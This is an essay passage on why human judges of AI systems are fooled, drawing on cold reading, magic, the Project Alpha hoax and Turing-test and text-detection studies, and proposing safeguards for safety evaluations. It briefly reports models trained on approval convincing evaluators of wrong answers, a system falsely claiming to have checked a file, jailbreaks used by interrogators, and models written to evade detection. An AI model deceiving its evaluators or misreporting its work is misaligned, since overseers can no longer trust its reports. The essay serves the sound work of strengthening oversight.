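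Clients also forgive or forget the misses. One of Freud's patients still spoke warmly of a fortune teller who had predicted that she would have twins, although she never had children. Freud attributed this to how badly she had wanted children at the time.

The psychic may be fooled as well. Hyman had come to believe firmly in palmistry. A professional mentalist then suggested that he tell clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. He tried it with a few of them, and the readings were as successful as ever. In a similar experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, people described a personal problem and asked a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about it. The answers came from a table of random numbers, but people typically felt sure that the counsellor had understood them.

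Hyman gives no counts for either case, but the method is sound. If clients are just as satisfied after someone breaks the link between the question and the answer, their satisfaction is no evidence that the link existed. Hyman called ELIZA's therapist script "a primitive cold reader" because it relied on stock phrases and on repeating what the patient had typed.

### The accidental psychic

*The LLMentalist Effect* (Bjarnason, 2023) applied this analysis to modern chatbots. Baldur Bjarnason, who writes about the software industry, saw two possible explanations for why so many people find chatbots intelligent. Either the industry had accidentally invented a new kind of mind, or the intelligence was an illusion in the user's mind. He chose the second and compared the illusion, stage by stage, with a psychic's con.

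| Stage | Psychic | Chatbot, according to Bjarnason |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Mostly believers attend | Enthusiasts use chatbots most, and sceptics stay away |
| Setting | The audience has learned that messages from spirits are often unclear | Hype promises near-intelligence, and words like "hallucination" excuse errors |
| First contact | Someone reacts to a guess aimed at a whole row | Some users take one answer and leave, while others begin a conversation |
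| Conversation | Generic statements seem specific to the client | Statistically likely replies seem specific to the user |
| Result | The client believes in the psychic's powers | The user believes that the chatbot can think |

He thinks nobody planned this illusion, which he calls "too clever" for the industry to have created on purpose. Developers train chatbots on ratings from people who often lack the time or knowledge to check facts, so the training rewards replies that sound accurate. In his view, this teaches a model to produce the kind of statements psychics use.

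The first part of this account has held up fairly well. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval made models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were correct. But each wrong answer, such as a faulty program, was specific to one task, unlike Forer's sketch, which worked for the whole class.

Bjarnason did not measure how generic the replies of chatbots are, but Forer's design suggests a way to. An experimenter could collect questions from many users and secretly give each user the reply written for someone else with a similar question. If users rated these replies as highly as the ones written for them, the replies would be working like a psychic's statements. That might well happen when people ask whether to leave a job, but surely not when they ask why their code doesn't run.

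The magician Joshua Jay describes how people fool themselves, without claiming that the machine can do nothing. In a 2026 interview, KQED's *Chatbots Don't Fool Us, We Fool Ourselves (With Joshua Jay)*, he explains that a magician who announces "a regular deck of cards" makes people wonder whether it is. If he just asks someone to shuffle the deck and take a card, they convince themselves that it is normal. Jay estimates that telling an audience something is a tenth as effective as letting them tell themselves, though this is a performer's rule of thumb.

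The interviewer, Jess Love, draws most of the parallels with chatbots. Jay's own main point about AI is that people at a magic show have agreed to be fooled, while people using technology may not know where the human part ends and the machine begins. Still, his deck of cards suggests a risk for evaluators. A rater who tries a system on a few of their own questions may come away more convinced than any advertisement could make them, even if those questions were too easy to reveal a fault.

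### What an impression cannot produce

Bjarnason's strong claim is that the intelligence exists only in the user's mind. Testing it requires a task where the user's mind can't contribute to the result, such as a calculation with one right answer. A sympathetic reader can't make a wrong number correct, whereas Forer's students both supplied the meaning of the personality sketch and graded it.

Suppose a model got the right final answer on 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, and the problems were unpublished, so it could not simply have repeated solutions it had seen. Even if each guess had a 50% chance of being right, someone guessing would get at least 49 right only about once in 22 trillion attempts at the set. Such a result would refute the strong claim, because no reader's goodwill could have produced it.

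The experiment by Zhao and colleagues produced a real but more modest result of this kind. GPT-5 distinguished its own answers from people's far more accurately than human judges did. The researchers already knew who had written each answer, so nobody's impression of GPT-5 could affect its score.

This counts against the strong claim, although recognising one's own writing is a narrow skill. Bjarnason could reply that a model can get answers right without understanding or experiencing anything, and that no score can show whether it does either. But he also wrote that delegating analysis or any other reasoning to a chatbot is like phoning a psychic, a comparison that holds only if the chatbot is incompetent.

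A weaker claim survives, that a pleasing conversation is poor evidence of competence or honesty. How much any observation should change a judge's mind depends on how much more often it occurs when the system is competent:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if competent) ÷ P(observation if incompetent)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of conversations with competent systems are pleasing, and 80% of conversations with incompetent systems are too. A judge who starts out thinking a system is 50% likely to be competent should raise that only to 53% after a pleasing conversation. A score of 49 out of 50 on hard physics calculations would be far stronger evidence, because an incompetent system would almost never achieve it. But it would be evidence of competence at physics, and a model that calculates correctly may still be dishonest about other things.

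### A magic trick presented as AI

If people readily imagine a mind behind a chatbot, they might do so even more when a machine does something they can't explain. Masters, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Explaining the inexplicable* by presenting a magic trick as a futuristic AI and recording how people explained it. They used the Wizard of Oz method, in which people secretly produce what appears to be a machine's behaviour.

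The researchers interpreted the explanations using Dennett's idea that we can explain a thing in different ways, such as by attributing beliefs and desires to it or by describing what it is designed to do. They suggest that when an AI is hard to explain, people may shift from attributing a mind to it to describing how it functions. This conclusion is tentative and comes from a six-page conference paper, but it goes against the idea that mystery automatically makes people see a mind.

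Such explanations can still credit a machine with too much. If the real method is a conjuring trick, someone who decides that an AI must be analysing tiny facial movements has credited it with an ability it doesn't have, even though they haven't attributed a mind to it.

### Belief after disclosure

Jay finds that people often ask him for advice after a show, such as whether to take a job in Phoenix, because he has just guessed their phone passcode. When he tells them it was a trick, some want to believe in it even more.

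In *Experiencing misinformation*, Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues (2022) examined this kind of belief at a university open day. An experimenter told 225 prospective students that they were about to see a psychic who had passed most of his preliminary tests. The performer named the colours that volunteers had chosen on a die, which secretly transmitted their choices to him. He deliberately got one of the five wrong to seem more realistic. He then pretended to relay messages from a dead father to a woman in the audience, who was his accomplice.

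Before the show, one group read in their booklets that the man was really a magician who used trickery. A second group also read that he did it with an accomplice, a gimmicked die and general statements that fit everyone. A third group got no warning.

Belief in psychic powers rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in the group without a warning, and by about 0.17 points in the group that knew only that the performer was a magician. It did not change significantly in the group that knew the methods. The paper's summary presents the 0.17-point rise as established, but that rise narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.054).

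The warnings had a similar effect on how people explained the show. Those who knew the methods rated a psychic explanation about 1.2 points lower than those without a warning did. The general warning lowered the rating by only about half a point, a difference that could be due to chance. But it made people more willing to call the show a trick, so many apparently accepted both explanations.

The direct comparison between the two warnings also fell short of significance (p = 0.08), so it is not certain that the specific warning worked better. The general warning was also at a disadvantage because it contradicted what the experimenter had just told everyone aloud and gave no supporting details. But the result fits the vanishing cigarette experiments, in which specific information seemed to help more than a general warning.

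*Magic makes you believe, even if you know it's a trick*, from Goldsmiths, University of London, describes a related study of 90 undergraduates that used a less supernatural claim. A performer found a coin hidden in a volunteer's hand, supposedly by reading tiny expressions and muscle movements. The students' belief that this was possible rose by a similar amount whether the researchers had introduced him as a magician or as a psychologist.

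Explaining the method afterwards worked better. In their second experiment, Kuhn and colleagues showed the psychic act to 125 psychology students and then revealed how it was done. Belief in psychic powers fell sharply and stayed down among the 78 students who answered again a week later. The researchers did not measure belief before the show, so part of the fall may have reversed a rise that the show caused.

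A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes resembles the general warning. A more specific notice would describe the mistake, for example that the system sometimes reports having checked a file it never opened. An experiment with raters could test whether the specific notice would make them more careful.

### Descriptions of AI

Experiments on whether descriptions of AI change how people view it have had mixed results. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, varied whether a news story described language models in human terms or as computation, and found no effect on the mental capacities that 529 people attributed to the models. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) did find an effect, using videos that presented the models to 470 people as machines, tools or companions. Videos may be more persuasive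 than news stories, or describing an AI's relationship with its users may matter more than changing the metaphor for how it works.

Neither result means that people will trust a system more when they see more of a mind in it. There is some support for that idea, since people trust self-driving cars more when the cars have a name, a gender and a voice, which don't affect how well they drive. But these features may make a car seem both more intelligent and more capable of feeling, and the two impressions could affect trust differently.

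### Intelligence, experience and advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. On a scale from 1 to 100, the averages were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants also rated whether ChatGPT was conscious, and 43% were sure it wasn't.

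The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's supposed choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers.

When the advice disagreed with them, people switched their answers 58% of the time. Switching gained them almost nothing, and they finished with 63% correct. This is expected, because when two equally accurate sources disagree about a question with two possible answers, each is right about half the time.

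People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice considerably more often, while those who attributed more capacity for experience to it did so slightly less often. The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional machine as biased or unpredictable. The study also found strong evidence against the idea that people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious would follow its advice more.

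People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow it (r = −0.10). A questionnaire alone would therefore have suggested that people trust a system more when it seems more human. Stated trust in the advice on this task did correlate fairly strongly with taking it (r = 0.58), but it left about two thirds of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The higher trust ratings that flattering chatbots receive may likewise overstate or understate how much people would rely on them.

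People whose adviser was right more often did not follow it significantly more, and they did not become more cautious over the 40 questions. They received feedback only on occasional attention checks, so they had little chance to learn how good the advice was. They must have relied mainly on what they already believed about ChatGPT.

These are correlations, so they don't establish that attributing intelligence to a system causes people to follow its advice. People who already rely on AI may come to think of it as intelligent, and those who used digital assistants more often did take more of the advice. The task was also about facts, and Colombatto and colleagues point out that a capacity for emotion might matter more than intelligence when people want advice about a relationship or their mental health.

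## What judges need to know

Judges bring their own beliefs about a system to an evaluation, as did the people who took ChatGPT's supposed advice. Some of these beliefs protect against deception, but a scientific education does not necessarily teach them. Researchers at a university laboratory learned this in the early 1980s, when they tested two young men who said they could bend metal with their minds.

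### Project Alpha

The McDonnell Laboratory for Psychical Research opened at Washington University in St. Louis in 1979, with five years of funding and the physicist Peter Phillips as director. Phillips was interested in psychokinesis, the supposed power to affect objects by thought, which the performer Uri Geller had made famous by bending spoons. Two young magicians, Mike Edwards and Steve Shaw, suggested a hoax to James Randi, a professional magician and critic of psychic claims. Randi chose the new laboratory as his main target and told the two magicians to pose as psychic metal-benders.

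The fullest record of the affair is *The Project Alpha Papers*, an annotated archive by Storm and Phillips (2015). It includes articles by both supporters and critics of the hoaxers, but it isn't neutral. It grew out of a book planned by Michael Thalbourne, the laboratory's principal researcher, who felt the hoax had unjustly damaged his reputation.

Edwards and Shaw produced all their effects by trickery, and simple misdirection was often enough. Randi described one method in the *Skeptical Inquirer* in 1983. The researchers identified their spoons with paper tags on loops of string, and the magicians swapped the tags. When the researchers measured the spoons again, the shapes seemed to have changed, even if the measurements were accurate, because the tags were now on different spoons.

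Meanwhile, Randi was advising the laboratory on how to avoid being fooled. By his own account, he began with a list of eleven precautions, including never letting the subjects change the procedure during a test. The researchers did not act on his advice until the summer of 1981. Phillips disputes how clear the warnings were. In another version of *The Project Alpha Papers*, he agrees that Randi sent several recommendations but says only one letter stated outright that the two men were frauds. That letter came after the laboratory had asked for Randi's help, and the researchers changed their approach because of it.

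Phillips and his colleagues also heard a rumour of the hoax, but treated it as hearsay. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had overheard a conversation about the hoax and told two parapsychologists, one of whom passed the news to the laboratory without saying where it came from.

In August 1981 they presented a paper on "two new psychic metal-benders" to the Parapsychological Association and showed a videotape. After talking to Randi, they had added words like "apparently" throughout the paper. Phillips points out that the tape opened with a statement that they were not claiming genuine psychokinesis and wanted advice on how to do better. Experienced parapsychologists were sceptical of these first reports.

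Thalbourne joined late that year and directed new experiments under strict controls. One tested whether the two men could reproduce hidden drawings, and another whether they could affect objects. Nothing psychic happened in either, and the laboratory stopped working with them in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference in January 1983.

### Who corrected the mistake

Randi called Project Alpha a scientific experiment to test whether the laboratory could cope with magicians. The science writer Martin Gardner praised it as a landmark. He thought researchers should be suspicious from the start of anyone who claims psychic powers, and he recommended hidden cameras. Phillips replies that the university's committee on human subjects would have objected to the cameras. He complains mainly that the critics described his early errors at length and hardly mentioned the later experiments,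 in which no fraud occurred. He argues that researchers in every field make mistakes and then correct them, and that his laboratory did the same.

He has a point, since the laboratory never announced that the two men were genuine and had stopped seeing effects well before the press conference. But the researchers did not work out the trickery themselves. They tightened their controls after a magician warned them that they were probably dealing with tricksters and told them what precautions to take. They were trained to measure carefully, but careful measurement is little help if the subject can switch the objects.

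Project Alpha was weak as an experiment, though. It involved mainly one laboratory and had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether Randi's specific precautions, his accusation or the rumour did most to change the researchers' minds. Phillips says that the possibility of trickery alone was enough. The vanishing cigarette and fake psychic studies suggest that specific information protects people better than a general warning, but Phillips had received both.

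The consequences are also disputed. Wiseman (1992), in *The Assessment of Psychic Claimants*, writes that the revelation contributed to the laboratory losing its funding and eventually closing, but the original five-year term was due to end in 1984 anyway.

Many people concluded that a magician should attend such experiments. The sociologist Harry Collins disagreed and suggested that researchers instead challenge magicians to produce the same effect under the planned controls. If a magician succeeds, the controls aren't good enough, and the researchers learn this before they test anyone who might be a fraud.

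### How observers explain a psychic demonstration

Richard Wiseman, a psychologist and magician, wrote his doctoral thesis on how observers work out whether a demonstration is genuine. He divided the process into steps and asked how a fraud could interfere with each one.

| What the observer does | How a fraud can interfere |
|---|---|
| Decides whether this is a magic trick or a real psychic display | Encourages the observer to see a trick as the real thing |
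| Thinks of ways to fake the effect | Keeps the true method from coming to mind, or suggests a wrong one |
| Judges whether each of these is plausible | Makes the true method seem too simple, or beyond the performer's skill |
| Sets up controls against the plausible ones | Lets the observer guard against the wrong method, or gets around the right control |
| Runs the test and assesses the result | Causes errors in the procedure or in the interpretation |

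An observer can go through these steps during the demonstration or afterwards. Doing so afterwards is harder, because the observer has to reconstruct from memory what controls were in place.

The third step explains how someone can think of the right answer and still discard it. Swapping two paper tags is such a simple trick that a physicist might not believe anyone would try it in a laboratory. A fraud can also exploit the conditions that psychic powers supposedly need. Phillips deliberately gave Edwards and Shaw freedom at first to show what they could do. That is reasonable if the ability is real and delicate, but a magician would want the same freedom.

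Most of this model organises known tricks and is not a tested theory. Wiseman tested only one small part of it, how belief in psychic powers affects what people notice and remember, in a pilot study and two experiments. He also applied the model to a respected report on Eusapia Palladino, an Italian medium of the early twentieth century. He found that the controls the investigators described would not have kept an accomplice out. This doesn't prove there was an accomplice, but it removes the main reason to find the report convincing.

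The second step matters most for judges of chatbots. A judge who reads a good reply needs to think of ways a program could have produced it without understanding the question. The program may have turned the judge's own words around, given a reply that would suit anyone, or repeated an answer to a question it had seen before. Each of these methods suggests a test, such as typing gibberish or changing a detail in a well-known puzzle. A judge who has never heard of the methods has no reason to try the tests. Joseph Weintraub could say at once how to expose his winning program in 1991 because he had written it.

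### Who should sit on the jury

Turing wanted judges who lacked this knowledge. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion, he replaced the lone interrogator of his earlier paper with a jury whose members should "not be expert about machines". The jury would have to judge "quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man at the other end.

The committee behind the 1991 Loebner contest in Boston also chose judges without expertise in computing, as Turing had proposed, but it gave them less freedom than he would have. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said that jurors could ask anything, and that their questions need not really be questions, any more than those in a law court are. The machine could use "all sorts of tricks" in return. Under his rules, even a juror who knew nothing about computers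 might happen to try gibberish, which the Boston rules banned. Turing also thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

The usual reason for wanting lay judges is that they resemble the public. A test of whether a bot could pass as a person on a dating site, for example, should use judges who are like its users. Gonçalves attributes a similar reason to Turing, who expected that educated people would one day speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. A verdict by ordinary people would show that this change had happened, whereas experts might be too close to the subject to notice it.

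Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, goes further and argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is a mathematical abstraction, the average of a whole jury's verdicts, rather than a person. On this reading, a single gullible or brilliant juror doesn't matter much.

Combining judges' votes cancels out the mistakes they make independently, but not the ones they share. If five judges each have a 60% chance of being right and decide independently, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. The Finnish judges who took slang as a sign of humanity shared such a misconception, so adding more judges who believed the same thing would not have helped.

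A lay jury is therefore a good way to find out what the public would believe. Whether a difference exists, or whether a system is safe, doesn't depend on what most people know, so a lay jury is a poor test of either.

### Judges who asked and judges who read

*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) studied whether judges need to ask their own questions. It also tested whether judges who know a lot about language models do better than those who don't. In two-party games of up to five minutes, 111 undergraduates played as interrogators or human witnesses. They completed 616 games, 395 of them with a machine, which was either ELIZA or GPT-4o with one of nine prompts. Another 50 people from the same population then read and judged 50 transcripts each. GPT-4o also judged the transcripts.

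An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that readers did 16 points worse than interrogators, but it drew the two groups from different populations. In the present study the difference was 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two with the formulas for sensitivity and criterion.

| Judge | Machines called machines | Humans called machines | Correct overall | d' | c |
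|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators | 60% | 29% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Transcript readers | 53% | 27% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 8% | 49% | 0.73 | 1.04 |

The overall percentages are misleading because 64% of the witnesses were machines. A judge who answered "machine" every time would have matched the interrogators' score of 64%. The interrogators did have some skill, but the evidence for it is their d' rather than that score.

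The same problem affects GPT-4o. Rathi and colleagues conclude that it was less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines, but its d' was about the same as the students'. Its main weakness was a strong tendency to answer "human", which it did for 81% of the transcripts. These calculations are rough because they pool witnesses who differed a lot, but they suggest that GPT-4o could tell humans from machines about as well as the students could and needed much more evidence before answering "machine".

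The readers also shared a strong misconception that informal writing and spelling mistakes are signs of a human. When GPT-4o was prompted to write this way, they judged it human 84% of the time, significantly more often than they did real people. When the prompt simply asked it to pass as human, they judged it human only 30% of the time. The readers were paying attention, since they recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time.

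After the last transcript, the readers answered questions about themselves. Those who said they knew more about language models were not significantly more accurate, and neither were those who used them more, liked them more or thought them more intelligent. The readers' estimates of their own accuracy didn't predict their actual accuracy. The readers also didn't improve over the 50 transcripts, during which nobody told them whether they were right.

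With only 50 readers, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of knowledge. But familiarity with AI didn't predict accuracy among the 284 participants in Jones and Bergen's three-party games either, as Hager and colleagues note.

### People who edit machine-written text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report a much more encouraging result in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words and decide whether a person or a language model had written each one. Half the articles came from publications such as *National Geographic*, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers, who received no training or feedback, highlighted the clues they used and wrote a paragraph of explanation.

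Four of the first five readers did little better than guess. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then found four more people with a similar background, who all did about as well. Even without the first editor, whose score prompted the search, there is only about a 1 in 70 chance that these four would all outscore the four poor readers if background made no difference.

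| | Four readers who rarely or never wrote with AI | Five who often did |
|---|---|---|
| Machine articles called machine-written | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles called machine-written | 52% | 4% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

These rates correspond to a d' of about 0.1 for the inexperienced readers and 3.2 for the experienced ones, though the two groups were almost equally confident. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word, and often any neutral tone, as a sign of AI. The experienced ones knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed vague, optimistic endings and quotations in which every expert spoke the same way. One of them paid attention to names; an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles.

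The five experienced readers then judged 240 more articles, from other models and from models trying to avoid detection. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once. Individually, they averaged about 91% accuracy. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been wrong about twice, so they evidently shared few misconceptions. Each had favourite clues, and some readers noticed what others missed.

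Individual experts were less dependable when the model changed. One expert, who had never used Anthropic's Claude and relied heavily on words typical of OpenAI's models as clues, wrongly called 30% of human articles machine-written when Claude wrote the machine articles. Another had caught at least 87% of the machine articles in every earlier round but caught only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro. This expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. In the last round, o1-pro followed instructions based on the experts' own lists of clues, and the same expert caught none of its articles, while the other four caught between 87% and 100%.

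This reader had learned from experience a rule that worked on earlier models. The rule failed on a new model in the same way the Finnish judges' rule did, and the reader could not find out because nobody said which verdicts were wrong.

### Practice with feedback

The obvious remedy is to tell judges when they are wrong. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* by randomly assigning 254 Czech speakers to two groups. Everyone saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. In each pair, one passage was the real continuation of a Czech text, and the other was written by GPT-4o, which had been given the beginning of the text and asked to continue in the same style. Participants picked the passage they thought was human, rated their confidence and said which passage was easier to read. One group learned the right answer after every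 pair, while the other saw only their total scores at the end.

The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time (95% interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for the group without it. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% from each pair to the next, more than doubling over the session. The other group did not improve, and neither had the readers of chat transcripts.

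Nobody told the participants what to look for, but feedback corrected some of their assumptions. People found the machine's passage easier to read about 70% of the time, and they tended to think the easier passage was the human one. This misled both groups, but the group with feedback much less. People without feedback also expected machines to write in a stiff, formal style, and a few were consistently wrong, presumably because they stuck to a bad rule. That pattern did not appear in the group with feedback.

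Another reason to give judges feedback is that it can make their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Participants who got no feedback were less accurate the more confident they felt, and when they were most confident they were right less than half the time. In the group with feedback, the most confident answers were the most accurate. Giving extra weight to confident verdicts from untrained judges may therefore make an evaluation's result worse.

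Practice may work better than instruction. Milička and colleagues describe a 2021 study that tried three kinds of brief training: a list of useful and misleading clues, labelled examples with explanations, and a labelled pair to compare. All three seemed to help, but only the examples with explanations helped significantly. Instruction also had limited benefit when Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guidebook of the experts' clues. At best, the guidebook raised the share of machine-written articles that GPT-4o caught from 71% to 78%, and it also increased false alarms.

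The Czech study doesn't show how long the improvement lasts or whether it carries over to another model. All the machine passages came from one version of GPT-4o with the same instructions, so participants may have learned to recognize only that system's style.

### Why the findings conflict

People who often wrote with AI were excellent judges in one study, but in several others frequent AI use made little or no difference. In the Czech experiment, for example, it did not predict accuracy in either group. These results conflict less than they seem to.

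Most surveys ask how often people use AI, not what they do with it, so someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day gives the same answer as someone who edits its prose for a living. Russell and colleagues classed the recipe user as inexperienced. If they had grouped the two together, one of their tests would probably also have found no effect of frequency. When surveys ask people how much they know about AI, people may also misjudge their own knowledge.

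Editing also provides feedback. Editors who correct a model's drafts know that the model wrote them, so each draft shows them what AI text looks like. People who come across AI text in online posts usually never learn which posts were machine-written. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) summarises a study in which more exposure to a mixture of human and AI content didn't improve detection, and may even have made AI text seem more human. The only trait that strongly predicted success in that study was fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Feedback is a plausible explanation of the editors' skill, but it is untested because nobody randomly assigned people to spend a year editing.

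The length of the text matters too. Suppose that 100 words give a skilled reader a d' of 0.8, and that each further 100 words provide independent evidence of the same strength. Sensitivity then grows with the square root of the length:

d' for 900 words = 0.8 × √9 = 2.4

An unbiased reader would be right about 66% of the time on the short text and 88% on the long one. Real sentences repeat the same clues, so the actual gain from length is smaller. A witness in a five-minute chat may write only a few dozen words, which leaves little room for a vague ending or a suspicious quotation. But length only helps readers who know what to look for. The inexperienced freelancers read whole articles and did no better than guessing.

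Finally, the AI witness in an imitation game is instructed to pass as human, but most of the models in the article study were not. This difference probably explains less of the gap, because the experts' majority vote was still correct on every article written to avoid detection.

More recent work suggests that long texts still contain clues, at least ones that a machine can find. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested current language models as detectors on 36,427 documents and found them competitive with specialised software. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 human judgments of news texts from six families of models and concluded that people cannot tell who wrote them. But it found that judges with expertise in the subject were more accurate, which would be impossible if the texts were indistinguishable. Judges also got tired, so even knowledgeable ones may need short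 sessions.

The experienced freelancers were tested on models from 2024, and their skill may not extend to models from 2026. To find out why they did so well, a researcher could show the same chat transcripts and articles from current models to similar freelancers and to people who use chatbots just as often for other purposes. If the freelancers lost their advantage on chats but kept it on articles, text length would be the likely reason. If they lost it on both, their knowledge would be out of date.

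### What experts get wrong

Judges also need the right kind of expertise. The psychiatrists who read PARRY's transcripts knew a lot about paranoia, but that did not help them recognise a program. Milička and colleagues describe a similar result with teachers who judged students' English essays. Experienced teachers were slightly better than novices at spotting AI when the writing was good, but they could not spot it when the writing was poor, apparently because they did not expect a machine to write badly on purpose.

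Magicians seem to have the right expertise for detecting tricks, and some researchers have credited them with a better intuitive understanding of spectators than scientists have. Kuhn and colleagues tested this claim in *Expertise in magicians* by surveying 197 magicians, who had been performing for an average of 26.5 years.

One question was about a mind-reading trick in which the magician names the number a spectator is thinking of. The spectator may choose from 1 to 4, from 1 to 10, and so on up to any number. The magicians predicted that audiences would be far more impressed as the range grew. But in an earlier experiment, people who watched the trick were about equally impressed whatever the range. The magicians greatly underestimated how impressive the easy version was and overestimated the hard one. They were thinking about the odds of a lucky guess. The audience presumably assumed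 that the magician had a secret method that would work as well for a thousand numbers as for four.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the magicians imagined the trick and rated all six versions together, which may have encouraged them to spread out their answers. But magicians made a similar mistake about the Criss-Cross card force. They thought the delay between the cut and the moment the spectator takes the card mattered most. When researchers varied the delay, it made no difference.

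Magicians did much better at predicting how often people would pick a card because of its position on the table. They also knew fairly well which secret methods the public knows about. The difference probably comes from the feedback they get. After every performance they see whether the spectator took the right card, but they rarely see what would have happened with a shorter pause. According to the survey, they judge their performances mostly by the audience's reactions and hardly ever use questionnaires.

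Experts on language models may be in the same position. They can learn from experience which tests expose a system without knowing why the tests work. They may also be poor at predicting what ordinary users will find convincing, so their predictions can't replace asking the public directly.

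## Safeguards for safety evaluations that rely on human judges

Even judges who know what to look for need a test that lets them find it. The evaluator controls most of the test's design: the questions, the comparison systems, the choice of judges, and the rule for turning their verdicts into a result.

The table lists ten safeguards and labels the evidence for each. "Tested" means that researchers have tried the safeguard with people judging text and found that it improved their verdicts or exposed their mistakes. "Partly tested" means that the evidence from such judges is indirect or mixed. "By analogy" means that the argument rests mostly on conjuring, psychical research or contests without a comparison group. Even for the tested safeguards, the evidence comes mainly from experiments in which people judged who wrote a text, not whether a system was safe.

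| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing unrestricted questions and enough time | Judges can't create the evidence they need | Partly tested |
| Having the evaluator, not the developer, fix the question plan | The developer steers judges toward what the system does well | By analogy |
| Putting a specialist in deception on the design team | The evaluator doesn't think of the method | By analogy |
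| Including known good and known bad systems as a sensitivity check | Judges who are guessing look like judges who found no difference | Tested |
| Matching the style of the answers | Judges reward wording instead of conduct | Partly tested |
| Reading the transcript a second time | Judges overlook evidence | By analogy |
| Selecting judges by tested skill | Judges lack the relevant knowledge | Tested, on articles only |
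| Giving feedback during training | Judges keep false beliefs about AI | Tested |
| Registering the pass criteria | The evaluator chooses a rule that suits the results | Partly tested |
| Checking verdicts against logs or task outcomes | Judges approve a false account | Tested |

### Questions and time

The main evidence for letting judges ask whatever they want is only a correlation. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games did best when they used nonsense and jailbreaks, which the 1991 Loebner rules would have banned.

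The evidence conflicts on whether longer conversations make judges more accurate. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues in which they did. But the number of messages made no difference in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, *Human or Machine?* found no trend with the length of spoken dialogues, and Hager and colleagues found no steady relationship in their transcripts.

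In *X-TURING*, Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) asked 236 volunteers which of two conversations involved a machine. GPT-4 passed as the human 52% of the time after 3 turns, 39% after 10 and 13% after 110. However, GPT-4 had written 100 of those 110 turns, playing both sides, and the judges read only the last ten. The drop from 10 turns to 110 therefore shows that GPT-4's imitation got worse over a long conversation, not that judges made good use of the extra time. The drop from 3 turns to 10 is better evidence about judges, but GPT-4 is now an old model.

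Extra time may help only judges who know how to use it. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had language models act as judges, each trying to tell a copy of itself from a different model imitating it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude was right 40% of the time with one turn and 90% with three or more. Gemini fooled the much smaller Ministral 8B nearly every time, however many turns Ministral had. If people are similar, an evaluator who pays for longer conversations should also make sure the judges don't spend them on small talk.

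A question plan can help with that, provided the developer doesn't write it. The developer of the program that won in 1991 chose whimsical conversation as its topic, which excused nearly any answer. The evaluator could instead write a few compulsory questions, keep them secret until the test, and leave the rest of the time free. Every round needs new questions, because developers can train a system on the old ones. Hager and colleagues withheld their detailed analysis of judges' errors for much the same reason. A plan that takes up all the time becomes another restriction.

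Evaluators have blind spots too, so they should involve a specialist in deception. The researchers in Project Alpha tightened their controls only after a magician had told them what to guard against. Before a safety evaluation begins, the specialist could try to get a dishonest system past the judges, and the evaluators could then fix any weakness the specialist found. This might take one person a few days. But specialists can be wrong about why their methods work, and they may know only tricks that are out of date.

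### Known answers and matched wording

A sensitivity check uses up judgments that could have gone to the system under test. ELIZA, which served as the check, took up 133 of the 1,023 games (13%) in Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments and 95 of the 396 (24%) in the longer one. Without those games, nobody could have told whether the interrogators who failed to identify Llama were trying.

The known bad system should resemble the one under test. A very crude system may be too easy to detect, but it can also be misleadingly hard. The commercial detector GPTZero recognised modern language models well but did little better than chance on ELIZA, because ELIZA's text is so unlike theirs. An evaluator who used only ELIZA to check the judges would have rejected the best judge in that study. The evaluation should also include a known good system, because judges who distrust everything will catch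 every bad system but also condemn the good one.

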